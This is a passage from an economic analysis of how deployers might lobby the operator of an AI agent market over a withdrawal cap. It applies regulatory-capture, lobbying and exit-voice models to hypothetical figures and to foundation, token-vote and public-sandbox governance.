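If several groups can reward or punish a rule-maker, it has little reason to give any of them everything they want. Peltzman worked this out in 1976 by putting Stigler's theory into mathematics. As Carrigan and Coglianese summarize it, a rational regulator seeks the outcome that brings the most total political support. Raising a regulated price wins support from producers and loses it from buyers. The regulator stops when the next increase would lose as much support as it gained, normally below the price a monopolist would choose.

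The same reasoning applies when the cap can be set anywhere between 2% and 10%. The model sandbox gives only the totals for the whole change, so the split into steps below is also invented. It assumes that large deployers benefit most from the first increases in liquidity and that the risk of a run grows faster as the cap rises.

| Rise in the monthly cap | Extra yearly gain to the five large deployers | Extra yearly loss to the small deployers |
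| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% to 4% | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| 4% to 6% | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| 6% to 8% | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| 8% to 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |

An operator that gives equal weight to a dollar lost by small deployers and a dollar gained by large ones will stop at 6%. If it gives the large deployers' dollars double weight, it will go to 8%. It would have to weight them more than five times as heavily to go to 10%. At 6%, the five get three-quarters of the money they wanted and the operator can point out that it refused half of the request, yet the small deployers lose $350,000 a year. Comparing the new cap with the old one is therefore a better way to look for signs of pressure than comparing it with the request, which makes every compromise look like resistance.

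### How much weight the operator gives to everyone else

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman gave the rule-maker's choice a simple formula in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a paper on tariffs. Each organized industry tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy. The government then picks the policy with the highest sum of contributions plus *a* times the welfare of the whole population, where *a* is a positive number. If each industry raises its offer by exactly what a better policy is worth to it, the government ends up choosing the policy that maximizes

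(gains of organized groups) + *a* × (gains of everyone, organized or not).

A dollar gained by a member of an organized group therefore counts as 1 + *a*, and a dollar gained by anyone else counts as *a*. Losses have the same weights, with a minus sign.

In the model sandbox, only the five large deployers are organized at first. Raising the cap to 10% gains them $1.2 million a year and lowers total welfare by $1.0 million, the loss to people outside. In millions of dollars, the operator loosens the cap if

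1.2 − *a* × 1.0 > 0,

which means if *a* is below 1.2. Now suppose the small deployers organize as well. Their loss of $1.2 million cancels the large deployers' gain in the first term, leaving −*a* × 1.0, which is negative for any positive *a*. The operator never loosens. If only half of the small deployers organize, the threshold is 0.6.

The threshold of 1.2 is uncertain because it depends on a guess about run losses. If small deployers expect to lose 3% of their balances in runs instead of 5%, total welfare falls by only $200,000 and the operator gives way at any *a* below 6. If they expect to lose 9%, total welfare falls by $2.6 million and the threshold drops to about 0.46.

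By the same formula, the five firms must pay the operator *a* times $1.0 million to make up for the welfare it gives up. If *a* is 0.1, that is $100,000, which one large deployer could pay out of its $240,000 gain. Once *a* passes 0.24, no single firm would pay the full amount, and at 0.5 it takes at least three firms to raise the $500,000. So an operator with a moderate concern for everyone else can turn Olson's privileged group into one that must coordinate to act. The model's assumed campaign budget of $150,000 would be enough only if *a* were below 0.15 and all of the money reached the operator.

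Attempts to measure *a* for governments have produced very high values. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to American trade barriers in a 1999 paper and found that the government gave welfare at least fifty times the weight of contributions. An operator with an *a* that high would not change the cap. Economists have found this hard to reconcile with how much tariffs cost, and some suspect that the model leaves out part of what lobbyists provide. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that money easily buys rules. A company or an industry foundation owes less to the general public than a government does, so its *a* may well be much lower.

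### What the staff know and the board does not

Grossman and Helpman model government as a single decision-maker. Carrigan and Coglianese criticize Stigler for a similar simplification, because he made little distinction between legislators and regulatory agency officials, although the two face different incentives. A sandbox is divided in the same way. Its board may set the cap while its risk staff study the accounts, advise on exemptions and approve large withdrawals.

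Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this division in a 1991 paper on regulatory capture. In their model, Congress sets the terms on which a firm operates but does not know how efficient the firm is. If an efficient firm can pass for an inefficient one, Congress overpays it. An agency sometimes learns how efficient the firm is, and it can hide its evidence but cannot forge any. The firm will therefore pay the agency to stay silent, up to the amount it would lose if Congress knew. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting, but the reward has to match whatever the firm could offer.

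Suppose one large deployer asks for its own 10% cap, and the board will agree unless it has reason to think the deployer would rush out in a scare. A staff analyst finds logs from an earlier scare that show the deployer selling within minutes. If the analyst reports this, the board refuses and the deployer loses its $240,000 a year. To prevent the report, the deployer can offer the analyst a well-paid job later, but such favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. If each dollar of benefit to the analyst costs the deployer $1.50, the most the analyst can receive is $160,000. The board would have to offer at least that much for honest reporting, which few boards would do.

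Laffont and Tirole found that the cheapest response is often to reduce the value of the favor being sought. If the board grants a cap of at most 4%, the exemption is worth half as much on the split assumed in the table above, and a reward of $80,000 is enough. But then a deployer who really is patient cannot get the higher cap either.

They also concluded that a group has more power over an agency when it benefits from keeping the agency's superiors ignorant. The large deployer wants the logs hidden, so it has a favor to buy from the staff. The small deployers want the logs published, which the staff should do anyway. This disadvantage is separate from the difficulty of organizing, and the small deployers would still have it if all 4,000 of them joined an association.

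An operator can give way without anyone taking a bribe. Posner noted that working at an agency often raises what an employee can later earn in private business, and argued that this gives officials good reason to work hard, since a reputation for laxity would hurt their prospects. But if a few large deployers are also the most likely future employers of a sandbox's risk analysts, the analysts have a reason not to annoy those deployers.

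### A company that its deployers pay

The simplest operator is a company that charges for the use of its market. Suppose it charges 1% of balances a year. Each large deployer pays $120,000, and the five together supply 60% of the company's revenue. The small deployers supply the other 40%, but each pays only $100, so the company has little reason to spend much staff time on a complaint from any one of them.

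If such a company counts only the welfare of people who hold balances, it leaves out the harm to outsiders, and the large deployers' gain from a higher cap cancels out the small deployers' loss. Raising the cap then doesn't change total welfare as the company counts it, so any contribution is enough to persuade it to raise the cap, whatever the value of *a* and however seriously it takes its duties to its customers.

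Credit rating agencies have a comparable conflict of interest. Investors rely on their bond ratings, but since the 1970s the bonds' issuers have mostly paid for them. Moody's began to charge issuers for rating corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the two firms' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging them too, because its ratings rose.

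The rating agencies' assessments of mortgage securities failed before the financial crisis, although the agencies had usually argued that a good reputation was worth more than any one fee. The US Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Faulty models, as well as the desire for fees, could explain this.

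A sandbox company is in a somewhat better position than a rating agency, because the small deployers the cap protects also pay the company. If they all left after a run, it would lose 40% of its revenue, while a rating agency loses no fee when an investor stops trusting it. Whether this helps depends on how far ahead the company looks, since large deployers make their requests every year and a run may not happen for a decade.

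### A foundation with paid seats

Much of the shared infrastructure for AI agents now belongs to industry foundations. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the non-profit Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, looks after open-source projects including the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The x402 Foundation supports x402, a protocol for automatic payments between machines, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase contributed to the Linux Foundation. An industry-run operator would probably allocate votes as these foundations do, although neither runs a sandbox economy or sets a withdrawal cap.

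The terms below come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page and from the charter in the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, as amended in May 2026.

| | Agentic AI Foundation | x402 Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top tier | Platinum, $350,000 a year, eight members, no places left | Premier, $200,000 a year, at most 20 members unless the board votes for more |
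| Board seats for the top tier | one for each member | one for each member |
| Next tier | Gold, $200,000, with a shared seat that members stand for | General, $25,000 to $75,000 by headcount, with one seat among them all |
| Other members | Silver, from $5,000, no guaranteed seat; approved non-profits join free, without a vote | approved non-profits and public bodies join free, without a seat |

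Each of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members has one representative on the committee that reviews new technical projects. The foundation lists these members as Anthropic, Microsoft, Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Gold members share one representative, from the e-commerce company Shopify, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, which Nalley (2026) wrote as chair of the board. The Platinum members therefore have eight votes and the Gold members have one. The lower tiers can join the working groups, including one on agentic commerce, and anyone can watch the committee's meetings. By late October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, more than twice as many as in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but this growth does not give the lower tiers more weight as long as the seats stay the same.

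The x402 charter requires a Premier member to show that it has made or plans substantial investments in the protocol, for example by assigning two full-time technical staff. Each representative on the board has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions once half the representatives are present. Changing the charter requires a two-thirds vote of the whole board and the Linux Foundation's approval. General members can nominate candidates for their representative if they have contributed to the code at least three times in the previous six months, but the board makes the selection.

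When the foundation began operating in July 2026, the Linux Foundation named 17 Premier members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, Google and Coinbase. With the General members' representative, the board has 18 seats. Nine directors are a quorum, so five can pass a resolution if only nine attend a meeting. Votes without a meeting need ten.

Suppose that a foundation with the x402 charter ran the model sandbox and that its board set the cap. A large deployer that wanted a seat only to raise the cap would pay $200,000 a year, plus at most $20,000 for the basic Linux Foundation membership that the charter requires. Its gain of $240,000 would just cover this if the vote succeeded, but would not cover the $350,000 that the Agentic AI Foundation charges for a seat. Most firms buy such seats for many reasons, though, so a large deployer may already have a vote when the cap comes up, at no extra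 cost.

The small deployers would be in a much weaker position. One firm with fewer than 100 employees would pay $25,000 for General membership and $5,000 to the Linux Foundation, as much as 100 small deployers together would lose in a year from the higher cap. An association of small deployers could join, but the charter gives membership rights only to the association's employees, not its members. The association would then compete for one seat that the large firms' representatives fill.

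Several rules in the charter limit the large firms. A group of related companies gets only one vote, so a deployer cannot buy three seats through subsidiaries. The board must encourage participation from any qualified organization, whether or not it competes with existing members. Most importantly, the board has no power over the technical project, which the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* describes as open to all contributors. If the withdrawal cap were in the protocol's code, large deployers could not change it through board seats alone. They would need influence with the engineers who maintain the code, many of whom may be their own employees.

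The foundation describes itself as "led by the industry, for the industry". Its chartered purpose is to raise and spend money in support of the protocol, and the charter does not mention small holders or the public. If an operator with such a charter loosened its cap, it would be hard to call this capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition, since the operator never had a protective purpose to abandon. It would fit Stigler's account more easily, because the industry would have controlled its regulator from the start.

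### A token vote

In a token vote, holders of a digital token vote on rule changes, usually with one vote per token. There is no separate rule-maker, so a lobby may have nobody to pay. If votes in the model sandbox are proportional to balances, the five large deployers hold 60% of the votes and can raise the cap by themselves in an afternoon. If the vote required a two-thirds majority, they would need another 6.7% of the votes, or 667 of the 4,000 small deployers, whom they could probably persuade with a fraction of the $1.2 million gain.

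Low turnout makes the large holders even stronger. One large deployer with 12% of the votes beats all the small deployers together unless more than 30% of them vote. Three large deployers together can outvote the small ones at any turnout below 90%. Real token systems are often even less equal than the model sandbox. In 2022, Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, looked at ten large projects with token votes and found that less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power.

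Stigler complained that elections do not let people take part in proportion to their interest and knowledge. Token voting partly fixes this, because deployers with more money in the sandbox get more votes. But it gives outsiders no vote, and it measures interest in dollars, even though a small deployer with all its working capital in the sandbox may suffer more from a run than a large one that keeps 2% of its assets there.

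Voters may also have no lasting stake in what they vote on. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed enough tokens to control a vote at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, and passed a proposal that sent the project's reserves to the attacker. The project lost about $180 million. This was theft, not lobbying, but a less extreme version would be legal in many places. A deployer that wanted to leave could borrow or buy votes for a week, help pass a looser withdrawal rule, and withdraw its balance without facing the consequences.

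### A public regulatory sandbox

A government could also host an agent market inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with some rules relaxed. The operator would then answer to the legislature that funds it and would not depend on participants' fees. Posner thought economists underrated this oversight, because agencies have to go back to the legislature for money every year. He also thought it would weaken over time as legislators turned to newer problems.

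The main criticism of these programmes is that they can privilege the firms they admit. Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020) that an admitted firm works under lighter rules and has closer access to the regulator, while a competitor with a similar product bears the full cost of compliance. Investors may also take admission as a sign of official approval. Research on the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016 suggests that admission does give firms an advantage. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche found that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering than firms that had not yet entered or never did. Some of that gain could reflect a useful service, since the regulator helps investors see which firms are sound. Knight and Mitchell object that equally sound firms outside the programme do not get the same chance.

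AI programmes have followed the financial ones. The European Union's AI Act, as first adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by August 2026. A firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, which partly addresses the worry about privilege.

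US states have acted before the federal government. Since 2024 Utah has let firms sign agreements with its AI office that soften the penalties for breaking certain rules during a trial. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets firms test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in all. These programmes cover legal obligations, not withdrawals from an agent market, so they are precedents only for admitting firms.

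If a regulator did host such a market, the requests would probably change, because the deployers already inside would have a reason to ask for strict admission standards for newcomers as well as looser withdrawal rules for themselves. Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. When he wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

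The regulator would also depend heavily on the deployers for information, since the point of a trial is to learn from the firms in it. An official who wants to know whether a 10% cap is safe would have to ask the firms that understand the market best, which also want the cap raised. A failed trial would embarrass the regulator too, so it might loosen the limits on withdrawals to keep participants from dropping out.

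## Predicting whether deployers will leave or lobby

A deployer that dislikes the withdrawal cap can lobby against it, put up with it, or take its business elsewhere. The threat of leaving may influence an operator more than lobbying would. Predictions of which course an unhappy member will take usually start from Albert Hirschman's theory of exit and voice, which political scientists have since turned into game-theoretic models with exact payoffs.

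### Hirschman's two responses to decline

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, asked what people do when a firm, organization or state they rely on gets worse. Some leave, for example by buying from another firm, which he called exit. Others stay and try to change things by complaining, organizing or voting, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit, while political scientists had mostly studied voice. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously*, a fifty-year retrospective on the book, recalls an example Hirschman used against his fellow economists. Milton Friedman wanted parents to express their views about schools by moving their children to better ones, and Hirschman replied that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

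Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though trucks competed with them over long distances. The government covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to fear losing customers, and the shippers most likely to complain were the first to switch to trucks. Exit was therefore ineffective, while voice was, in Hirschman's words, "fatally weakened". He saw the same pattern in public schools, where the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and officials may even welcome the drop in complaints.

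When quality falls, the first customers to leave may be those who valued the product most, because they notice the decline and will pay more for something better. A price rise first drives away those who barely wanted the product.

A little competition can therefore be worse than none. If managers don't mind losing customers, and the most vocal customers are the ones who leave, a monopoly might face more pressure to reform because its critics can't leave. This doesn't hold for a firm that depends on its sales and reacts when they fall. The sandbox operator most like the Nigerian railways would be one whose income doesn't depend on deposits, such as a foundation funded by membership dues.

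Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice time to work. He thought it also mattered how much people had given up to join. Immigrants who had given up a great deal to reach the United States were slow to admit that anything was wrong with it, but once they did, they pressed for reform with unusual force. A deployer that spent a year adapting its agents to one sandbox might behave similarly. A deployer that can't withdraw its money because of a cap may stay just as long without feeling any loyalty.

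### Two ways of leaving a sandbox

Researchers have found the theory hard to test. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of the work that followed the book, calls the results somewhat disappointing and recommends separating different aspects of exit and voice. Dowding and John's *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* does this for local services by distinguishing between moving house, switching from a public to a private provider, and switching between public providers.

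A deployer in a sandbox can similarly withdraw the value it already holds or stop adding more. The withdrawal rule restricts only withdrawals, so it doesn't stop a deployer from sending its agents and next month's money to another market.

Under the 2% cap, a large deployer that wants to leave the model sandbox withdraws $240,000 a month for 50 months. On average over the first year, only about 12% of its $12 million has left. If the operator is a company that charges 1% of balances a year, as in the earlier example, it loses about $14,400 of the deployer's $120,000 in fees that year. The deployer pays another $250,000 in fees while it withdraws its balance.

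Stopping deposits takes effect at once, but how much it hurts the operator depends on how it earns its income and how fast the sandbox is growing. An operator that charges for each trade loses income as soon as the agents stop trading, while one that charges on balances keeps collecting fees on existing deposits and loses only the fees that new deposits would have brought in.

A deployer might also leave by selling its whole account to an outsider at a discount. The operator still holds the same balance under a new owner, so a threat to sell puts little pressure on the operator.

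Withdrawal caps also complicate Hirschman's choice between exit and voice, because deployers lobby for faster exit. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1974 that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak, and may do both or neither. A deployer that faces a 50-month exit could well withdraw the maximum every month while campaigning to raise it. The deployers that most want to leave would then be among the keenest lobbyists, and an operator that raised the cap to keep them happy would let them leave faster.

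### The game between a deployer and an operator

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) recasts Hirschman's theory as a game between a government and a citizen that begins after the government has taken something from the citizen. For the withdrawal cap, the operator can be treated as the government, a large deployer as the citizen, and the looser cap that the deployer wants as the thing at stake.

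The looser cap is worth 1 to the deployer, and keeping the tight one is worth 1 to the operator. These need not be the same number of dollars, because each player compares only its own payoffs. E is the deployer's payoff from leaving, where staying quietly under the tight cap counts as 0. L is what the operator gains if the deployer stays, and c is the cost of speaking up.

The deployer moves first and can leave, stay silent or speak. If it speaks, the operator either gives way or refuses. If the operator refuses, the deployer either leaves or stays.

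| How the game ends | Deployer gets | Operator gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Deployer stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| Deployer speaks, operator gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Deployer speaks, operator refuses, deployer leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Deployer speaks, operator refuses, deployer stays | −c | 1 + L |

The solution starts from the last move, when a deployer that the operator has refused will leave only if E is greater than 0. Knowing this, the operator never gives way to a deployer that would stay, since refusing gets it 1 + L and giving way gets it only L. If the deployer would leave, giving way gets the operator L and refusing gets it 1, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent if its L is greater than 1, and autonomous otherwise.

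The deployer's first move depends on E and on whether the operator is dependent. If E is 0 or less, the deployer says nothing, because the operator would ignore it. If E is positive and the operator is autonomous, it leaves without wasting c on lobbying. If E is positive and the operator is dependent, it lobbies and gets its way, unless E is above 1 − c, in which case it does better by leaving. Clark and colleagues give an example of this last case, in which wealthy parents could have forced a public school to improve but moved their children instead.

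In the game, voice therefore works only when the speaker can credibly leave and the listener needs the speaker to stay. Hirschman had suggested the reverse, that people decide whether to leave by judging whether voice will work.

The model sandbox illustrates how a cap affects both conditions. If a rival sandbox offered a 10% cap and were otherwise identical, a large deployer would gain $240,000 a year by moving everything there at once. Because it can move only 2% a month, it gains about $29,000 in the first year, which makes E about 0.12. Its $30,000 share of a joint campaign makes c 0.125. Winning is then worth far more than leaving, so the deployer would rather lobby. But if the move itself costs more than $29,000 and the deployer looks only a year ahead, it has no credible threat to leave.

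Suppose the small deployers pay a total of $400,000 a year in fees, and a looser cap would drive away a quarter of them. Keeping the cap tight is then worth $100,000 a year to the operator. If all five large deployers could leave overnight, the operator would lose $600,000 a year and would give way. Because the cap slows their exit, the operator loses only $72,000 in the first year. The total fees lost exceed the total benefit of refusing after about 17 months, so whether the operator gives way depends on whether it plans further ahead than that. If only one large deployer left, this would take more than 12 years.

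The cap thus protects the operator too, because it slows the exit of deployers who threaten to leave over it. The five can also make a much stronger threat together than separately, which gives them a reason to organize that Olson's calculation of shared costs leaves out.

### Why the powerful may never need to speak

Clark and colleagues then ask why a government would take something from people it depends on if they could leave. They add an opening move in which the government chooses whether to take it. A government that depends on people with a credible exit takes nothing from them, because they would either leave or force it to give back what it took. In this longer game nobody ever uses voice, because the government takes only from people who know that voice would fail.

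Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s. According to Schoppa, even governments led by Social Democrats kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could move its money abroad.

An operator's file of complaints may therefore be a poor guide to how exposed it is to pressure from deployers. An operator might never propose a tighter cap because everyone on its board knows that two large deployers would stop depositing the next day. It would then have no complaints or meetings with lobbyists on record. Changes that the risk staff drafted but the board never put forward would be better evidence.

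Deployers may also stay silent because they have nowhere else to go and so have little bargaining power. East Germans rarely protested, and most observers concluded that the communist government had little need of their support. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and large protests followed. The government's response showed that it had depended on its citizens all along. An operator that has heard no complaints under a tight cap may likewise face unexpected complaints when a rival opens.

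The theory predicts voice again once the players are unsure about each other. A deployer may speak because it wrongly believes that the operator needs it. A deployer that could not leave may also bluff that it could, and an operator that can't tell may give way. Clark and colleagues conclude that uncertainty tends to help citizens rather than governments, and that citizens who cannot leave should avoid revealing it. Deployers have a similar reason not to reveal how much of their software would work only in one sandbox.

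The same model supports a reasonable argument for a looser cap. In a version about taxes, a government leaves investors with mobile assets alone if it values future revenue enough, because they can be gone after one period. Under the 2% cap, a large deployer needs 50 months to leave. Suppose the operator doubles its fee to 2% of balances and the deployer starts to leave that day. Over the next 50 months, the operator collects about $500,000 on the shrinking balance, the same as it would have collected at 1% if the deployer had stayed. An operator with a shorter horizon than that collects more by raising the fee. Small deployers also need 50 months to leave, so a tight cap that protects them against runs also exposes them to overcharging.

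### When organizing is worth the trouble

Clark and colleagues assume that the group has already organized. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, makes organizing a choice. Members of an organization and its leaders divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get an amount q and the leaders get r. The two amounts add up to less than 1, so both sides can do better if the members stay. (Gehlbach's own symbols are longer.)

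Before any of this, the members may pay a cost w to organize. If they don't, the leaders make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of exactly q, just enough to keep them. If they do, the two sides bargain and split the gain from staying together equally. The members then get

q + (1 − q − r) / 2.

Organizing is worthwhile when w is less than (1 − q − r) / 2.

If q, r and w are all 0.2, unorganized members get 0.2 and organized members get 0.5, or 0.3 after subtracting w, so members organize. If a better alternative raises q to 0.6, unorganized members get 0.6. Organized members would get 0.7, or 0.5 after subtracting w, so members don't organize, and they are still better off than before. A better exit option makes voice more effective once members have organized, but it also gives them less reason to organize.

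Large deployers may lobby less after an operator loosens withdrawals because the operator treats them better before they lobby, so a drop in lobbying doesn't show that they have lost influence. Deployers also gain less from lobbying when the operator can easily replace those who leave, which raises r. Gehlbach suggests that this partly explains why many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly put up with months of unpaid wages, since dominant local employers had little to fear from their leaving.

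In this model, loyalty that makes leaving more painful lowers q, and the leaders offer members less. Loyalty that makes speaking up more satisfying lowers w and can leave members better off. A deployer that stays because of habit is in the first, weaker position.

Gehlbach also considers leaders who can make it harder for members to organize or leave. Leaders always gain by making it harder to organize. Making it harder to leave can help or hurt them, because members who can't leave will accept less but are more likely to organize. The East German government encouraged some of its loudest critics to emigrate while it kept everyone else in. An operator could similarly get rid of any small deployer who causes trouble by quietly refunding it in full. Hirschman makes a related point about Tokugawa Japan, where upper-class families adopted promising children from lower classes. He argued that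 letting a talented few rise can make a ruling group's position more secure than rigid separation would.

### When nobody can leave

Schoppa thinks both formal models miss half of Hirschman's argument because they leave out how people come to organize. He holds that being trapped is one cause. His main example, from the political scientist Luis Medina, is a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or find it cheaper nearby, so the increase may turn scattered discontent into an uprising. Schoppa cites a study that found protests after attempts to raise petrol prices in at least nineteen countries since 2006. People who stay also build the social ties through which they persuade one another to take part.

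He adds that voice can work without a threat. In both games, the two sides mostly know each other's payoffs and disagree over how to divide them. A real ruler often doesn't know how much a policy hurts, and may want to find out before the harvest fails. Research on early agricultural societies found that rulers set up councils more often where it was hard to tell how heavily they could tax farmers. An operator may also want to know whether its cap is making deployers miss payments to suppliers, even if none of them could leave.

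Schoppa combines the two effects in a curve that plots reform against how hard it is to leave. Reform is likely when leaving is very easy, because organizations fear losing people, and when leaving is impossible, because people organize. In between, many people find it too hard to leave but are not trapped enough to organize, so nothing changes.

The curve is a sketch that isn't based on data, and Schoppa calls for experiments and observational studies to test the idea. In a 2003 study of East German counties and towns that Gehlbach cites, Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found that protest rose with emigration where few people were leaving and fell with it where many were. Protest therefore peaked in the middle, where Schoppa expects the least pressure. But the study measured protest rather than reform, which is why Gehlbach considers the two accounts partly compatible. It also measured how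 many people left, which is not the same as how hard it was to leave.

A semi-permeable sandbox, being neither open nor sealed, probably puts small deployers in the middle zone, though the answer is different for large ones. Small deployers can't get their money out quickly, but each can stop adding to it and let it drain away at $200 a month without talking to the others. The operator sees a slow decline and receives no explanation. Sealing the sandbox might push small deployers to organize, but a $10,000 balance is less necessary than water, and Schoppa's mechanisms depend on ties between neighbours that owners of trading agents may not have.

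The five large deployers are much less likely to stop lobbying in the middle zone. Schoppa's dip depends on the difficulty of organizing many people, and any one of the five could pay for a campaign out of its own gain. Their problem under the 2% cap is that their threat to leave is weak. So a cap in the middle range may lead the people it protects to stop lobbying while the deployers it constrains continue.

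### What an allowance for small accounts would do

The obvious way to help small deployers is to let them leave faster. Suppose the operator keeps the 2% cap but lets every account withdraw up to $10,000 a month if that is more than 2% of its opening balance. The consequences below are inferences from Hirschman's argument and the games, using the model sandbox's invented numbers, and don't describe any real operator.

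| | 2% cap alone | 2% cap with the allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a small deployer to leave | 50 months | 1 month |
| Time for a large deployer to leave | 50 months | 50 months |
| Most that can leave in the first month | $2 million | $41.2 million |

Each small deployer is now much better protected against being overcharged or stuck behind a large seller in a run. But if all 4,000 leave at once, they will be trying to sell $40 million when, in the earlier example, buyers would take only $6 million at a good price. An allowance of $1,000 a month would limit the monthly total to $5.2 million and still let a small deployer leave in ten months.

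The allowance also changes who is left to argue. Suppose half the small deployers leave over a year or two, in quiet conditions. If Hirschman is right, the first to go will include those who read the operator's notices and would have organized the others. V falls to $80 million, and the large deployers' share rises from 60% to 75%. A 10% cap would then cost the remaining small deployers $600,000 a year instead of $1.2 million. The five large deployers would still stand to gain $1.2 million and still have to wait 50 months to leave, so they would have good reason to keep lobbying.

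In Grossman and Helpman's formula, the operator gives everyone's welfare a weight of *a*. Originally, the operator raised the cap only if *a* was below 1.2. With half the small deployers gone and the loss to outsiders still at 1% of V, it raises the cap at any *a* below 6. Part of that shift is reasonable, because fewer people are left to be hurt. The rest harms people outside the sandbox, who still stand to lose $800,000 a year and had unknowingly relied on small deployers to object.

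The allowance may help small deployers by attracting others who would not otherwise have joined, which would add to the opposition to raising the cap. It also lets those already inside credibly threaten to leave, and because the company depends on fees, this could be more effective than lobbying. If raising the cap made all the small deployers leave within a month, the company would lose about $367,000 in the first year. If refusing to raise it made all five large deployers start to leave, it would lose $72,000. A company that expected both reactions would keep the cap even if no small deployer lobbied.

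The allowance is much more dangerous under a token vote, because small deployers who leave take their votes with them. Once half of the small deployers have left, the five large deployers have enough votes to pass a change that needs a two-thirds majority on their own.

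## How the pressure changes as the value inside grows

The model sandbox holds $100 million, and a successful one could grow far beyond that. As balances grow, each deployer has more to gain from a looser cap, while the cost of lobbying for one may hardly change, so growth tends to bring more lobbying. How much more depends on who owns the new money. Growth can also give the operator better reasons to refuse to loosen the cap.

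### The same five deployers at different sizes

Suppose every balance grows in step with the inside value, V, so that each large deployer keeps 12% of it and each small one keeps 0.01%. A campaign still costs $150,000. Raising the cap from 2% to 10% still gains a large deployer 2% of its balance a year, which comes to

0.12 × 0.02 × V = 0.0024 V.

If *n* large deployers share the bill, they break even when *n* × 0.0024 V = $150,000, or

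V = $62.5 million / *n*.

All five together can therefore cover the $150,000 cost once V reaches $12.5 million. Two can cover it from $31.25 million, and one alone from $62.5 million. A small deployer loses 3% of its balance, or 0.000003 V, which reaches $150,000 only when V is $50 billion.

| Inside value, V | Yearly gain to one large deployer | Fewest large deployers who could cover $150,000 | Yearly loss to one small deployer | Fewest small deployers who could cover $150,000 |
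| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $24,000 | all 5 fall short | $30 | all 4,000 fall short |
| $12.5 million | $30,000 | 5 | $37.50 | 4,000 |
| $31.25 million | $75,000 | 2 | $93.75 | 1,600 |
| $62.5 million | $150,000 | 1 | $187.50 | 800 |
| $100 million | $240,000 | 1 | $300 | 500 |
| $1 billion | $2.4 million | 1 | $3,000 | 50 |
| $50 billion | $120 million | 1 | $150,000 | 1 |

Each group has 1.2% of V at stake at every size, but one large deployer always has as much at stake as 800 small ones. Growth eventually helps the small deployers, because when V reaches $1 billion, 50 of them could together pay for a defence, each with $100,000 inside and $3,000 a year to lose. But at that size, any one of the large deployers would gain 16 times what a campaign costs.

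Growth still matters after a single firm can afford to campaign, because that firm may wait for another to go first. If the five firms decide separately, the chance that nobody campaigns in a given year is the ratio of the campaign's cost to one firm's gain, raised to the power 5/4. This chance falls from 56% at $100 million to 23% at $200 million and 3% at $1 billion. Growth also lets a lone campaigner accept a lower chance of success, since it needs 62.5% to break even at $100 million but only 6.25% at $1 billion. Large deployers are therefore likely to revive requests that the operator refused when the sandbox was smaller.

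### Growth by entry and growth by concentration

A lone campaigner needs a balance of $7.5 million whatever the size of the sandbox, so the value inside, V, predicts lobbying only to the extent that it predicts large balances.

Suppose 50 large deployers, instead of five, share the same 60% of V, so that each holds 1.2%. Each would gain 0.00024 V a year from the looser cap, so one firm would cover the cost of a campaign alone only once V reached $625 million. At that value, each of five equal firms would gain $1.5 million a year. When V is $100 million, each of the 50 gains $24,000, and seven would have to join to cover the cost. All 50 together still break even at $12.5 million, because the group's total gain is the same, but collecting from 50 firms is harder than collecting from five.

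The arrival of new firms doesn't always reduce the pressure on the operator. If five more firms arrive with $12 million each, V rises to $160 million, but each of the ten still gains $240,000, so any of them would still pay for a campaign alone. New firms lower the pressure when they are small or win business that would otherwise have gone to the largest firms.

Tomašev and colleagues, in their December paper, say that common standards for connecting agents lower the cost of joining an agent economy. If that cost falls close to zero, they think adoption could be so fast that the economy outgrows its safety infrastructure. They also warn that firms with better systems for coordinating their agents may "accumulate disproportionate economic advantages". An agent market could well grow in both ways, first by entry as many firms join and later by concentration as a few of them pull ahead. An operator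 that measured its exposure during the first phase would then underestimate its exposure in the second.

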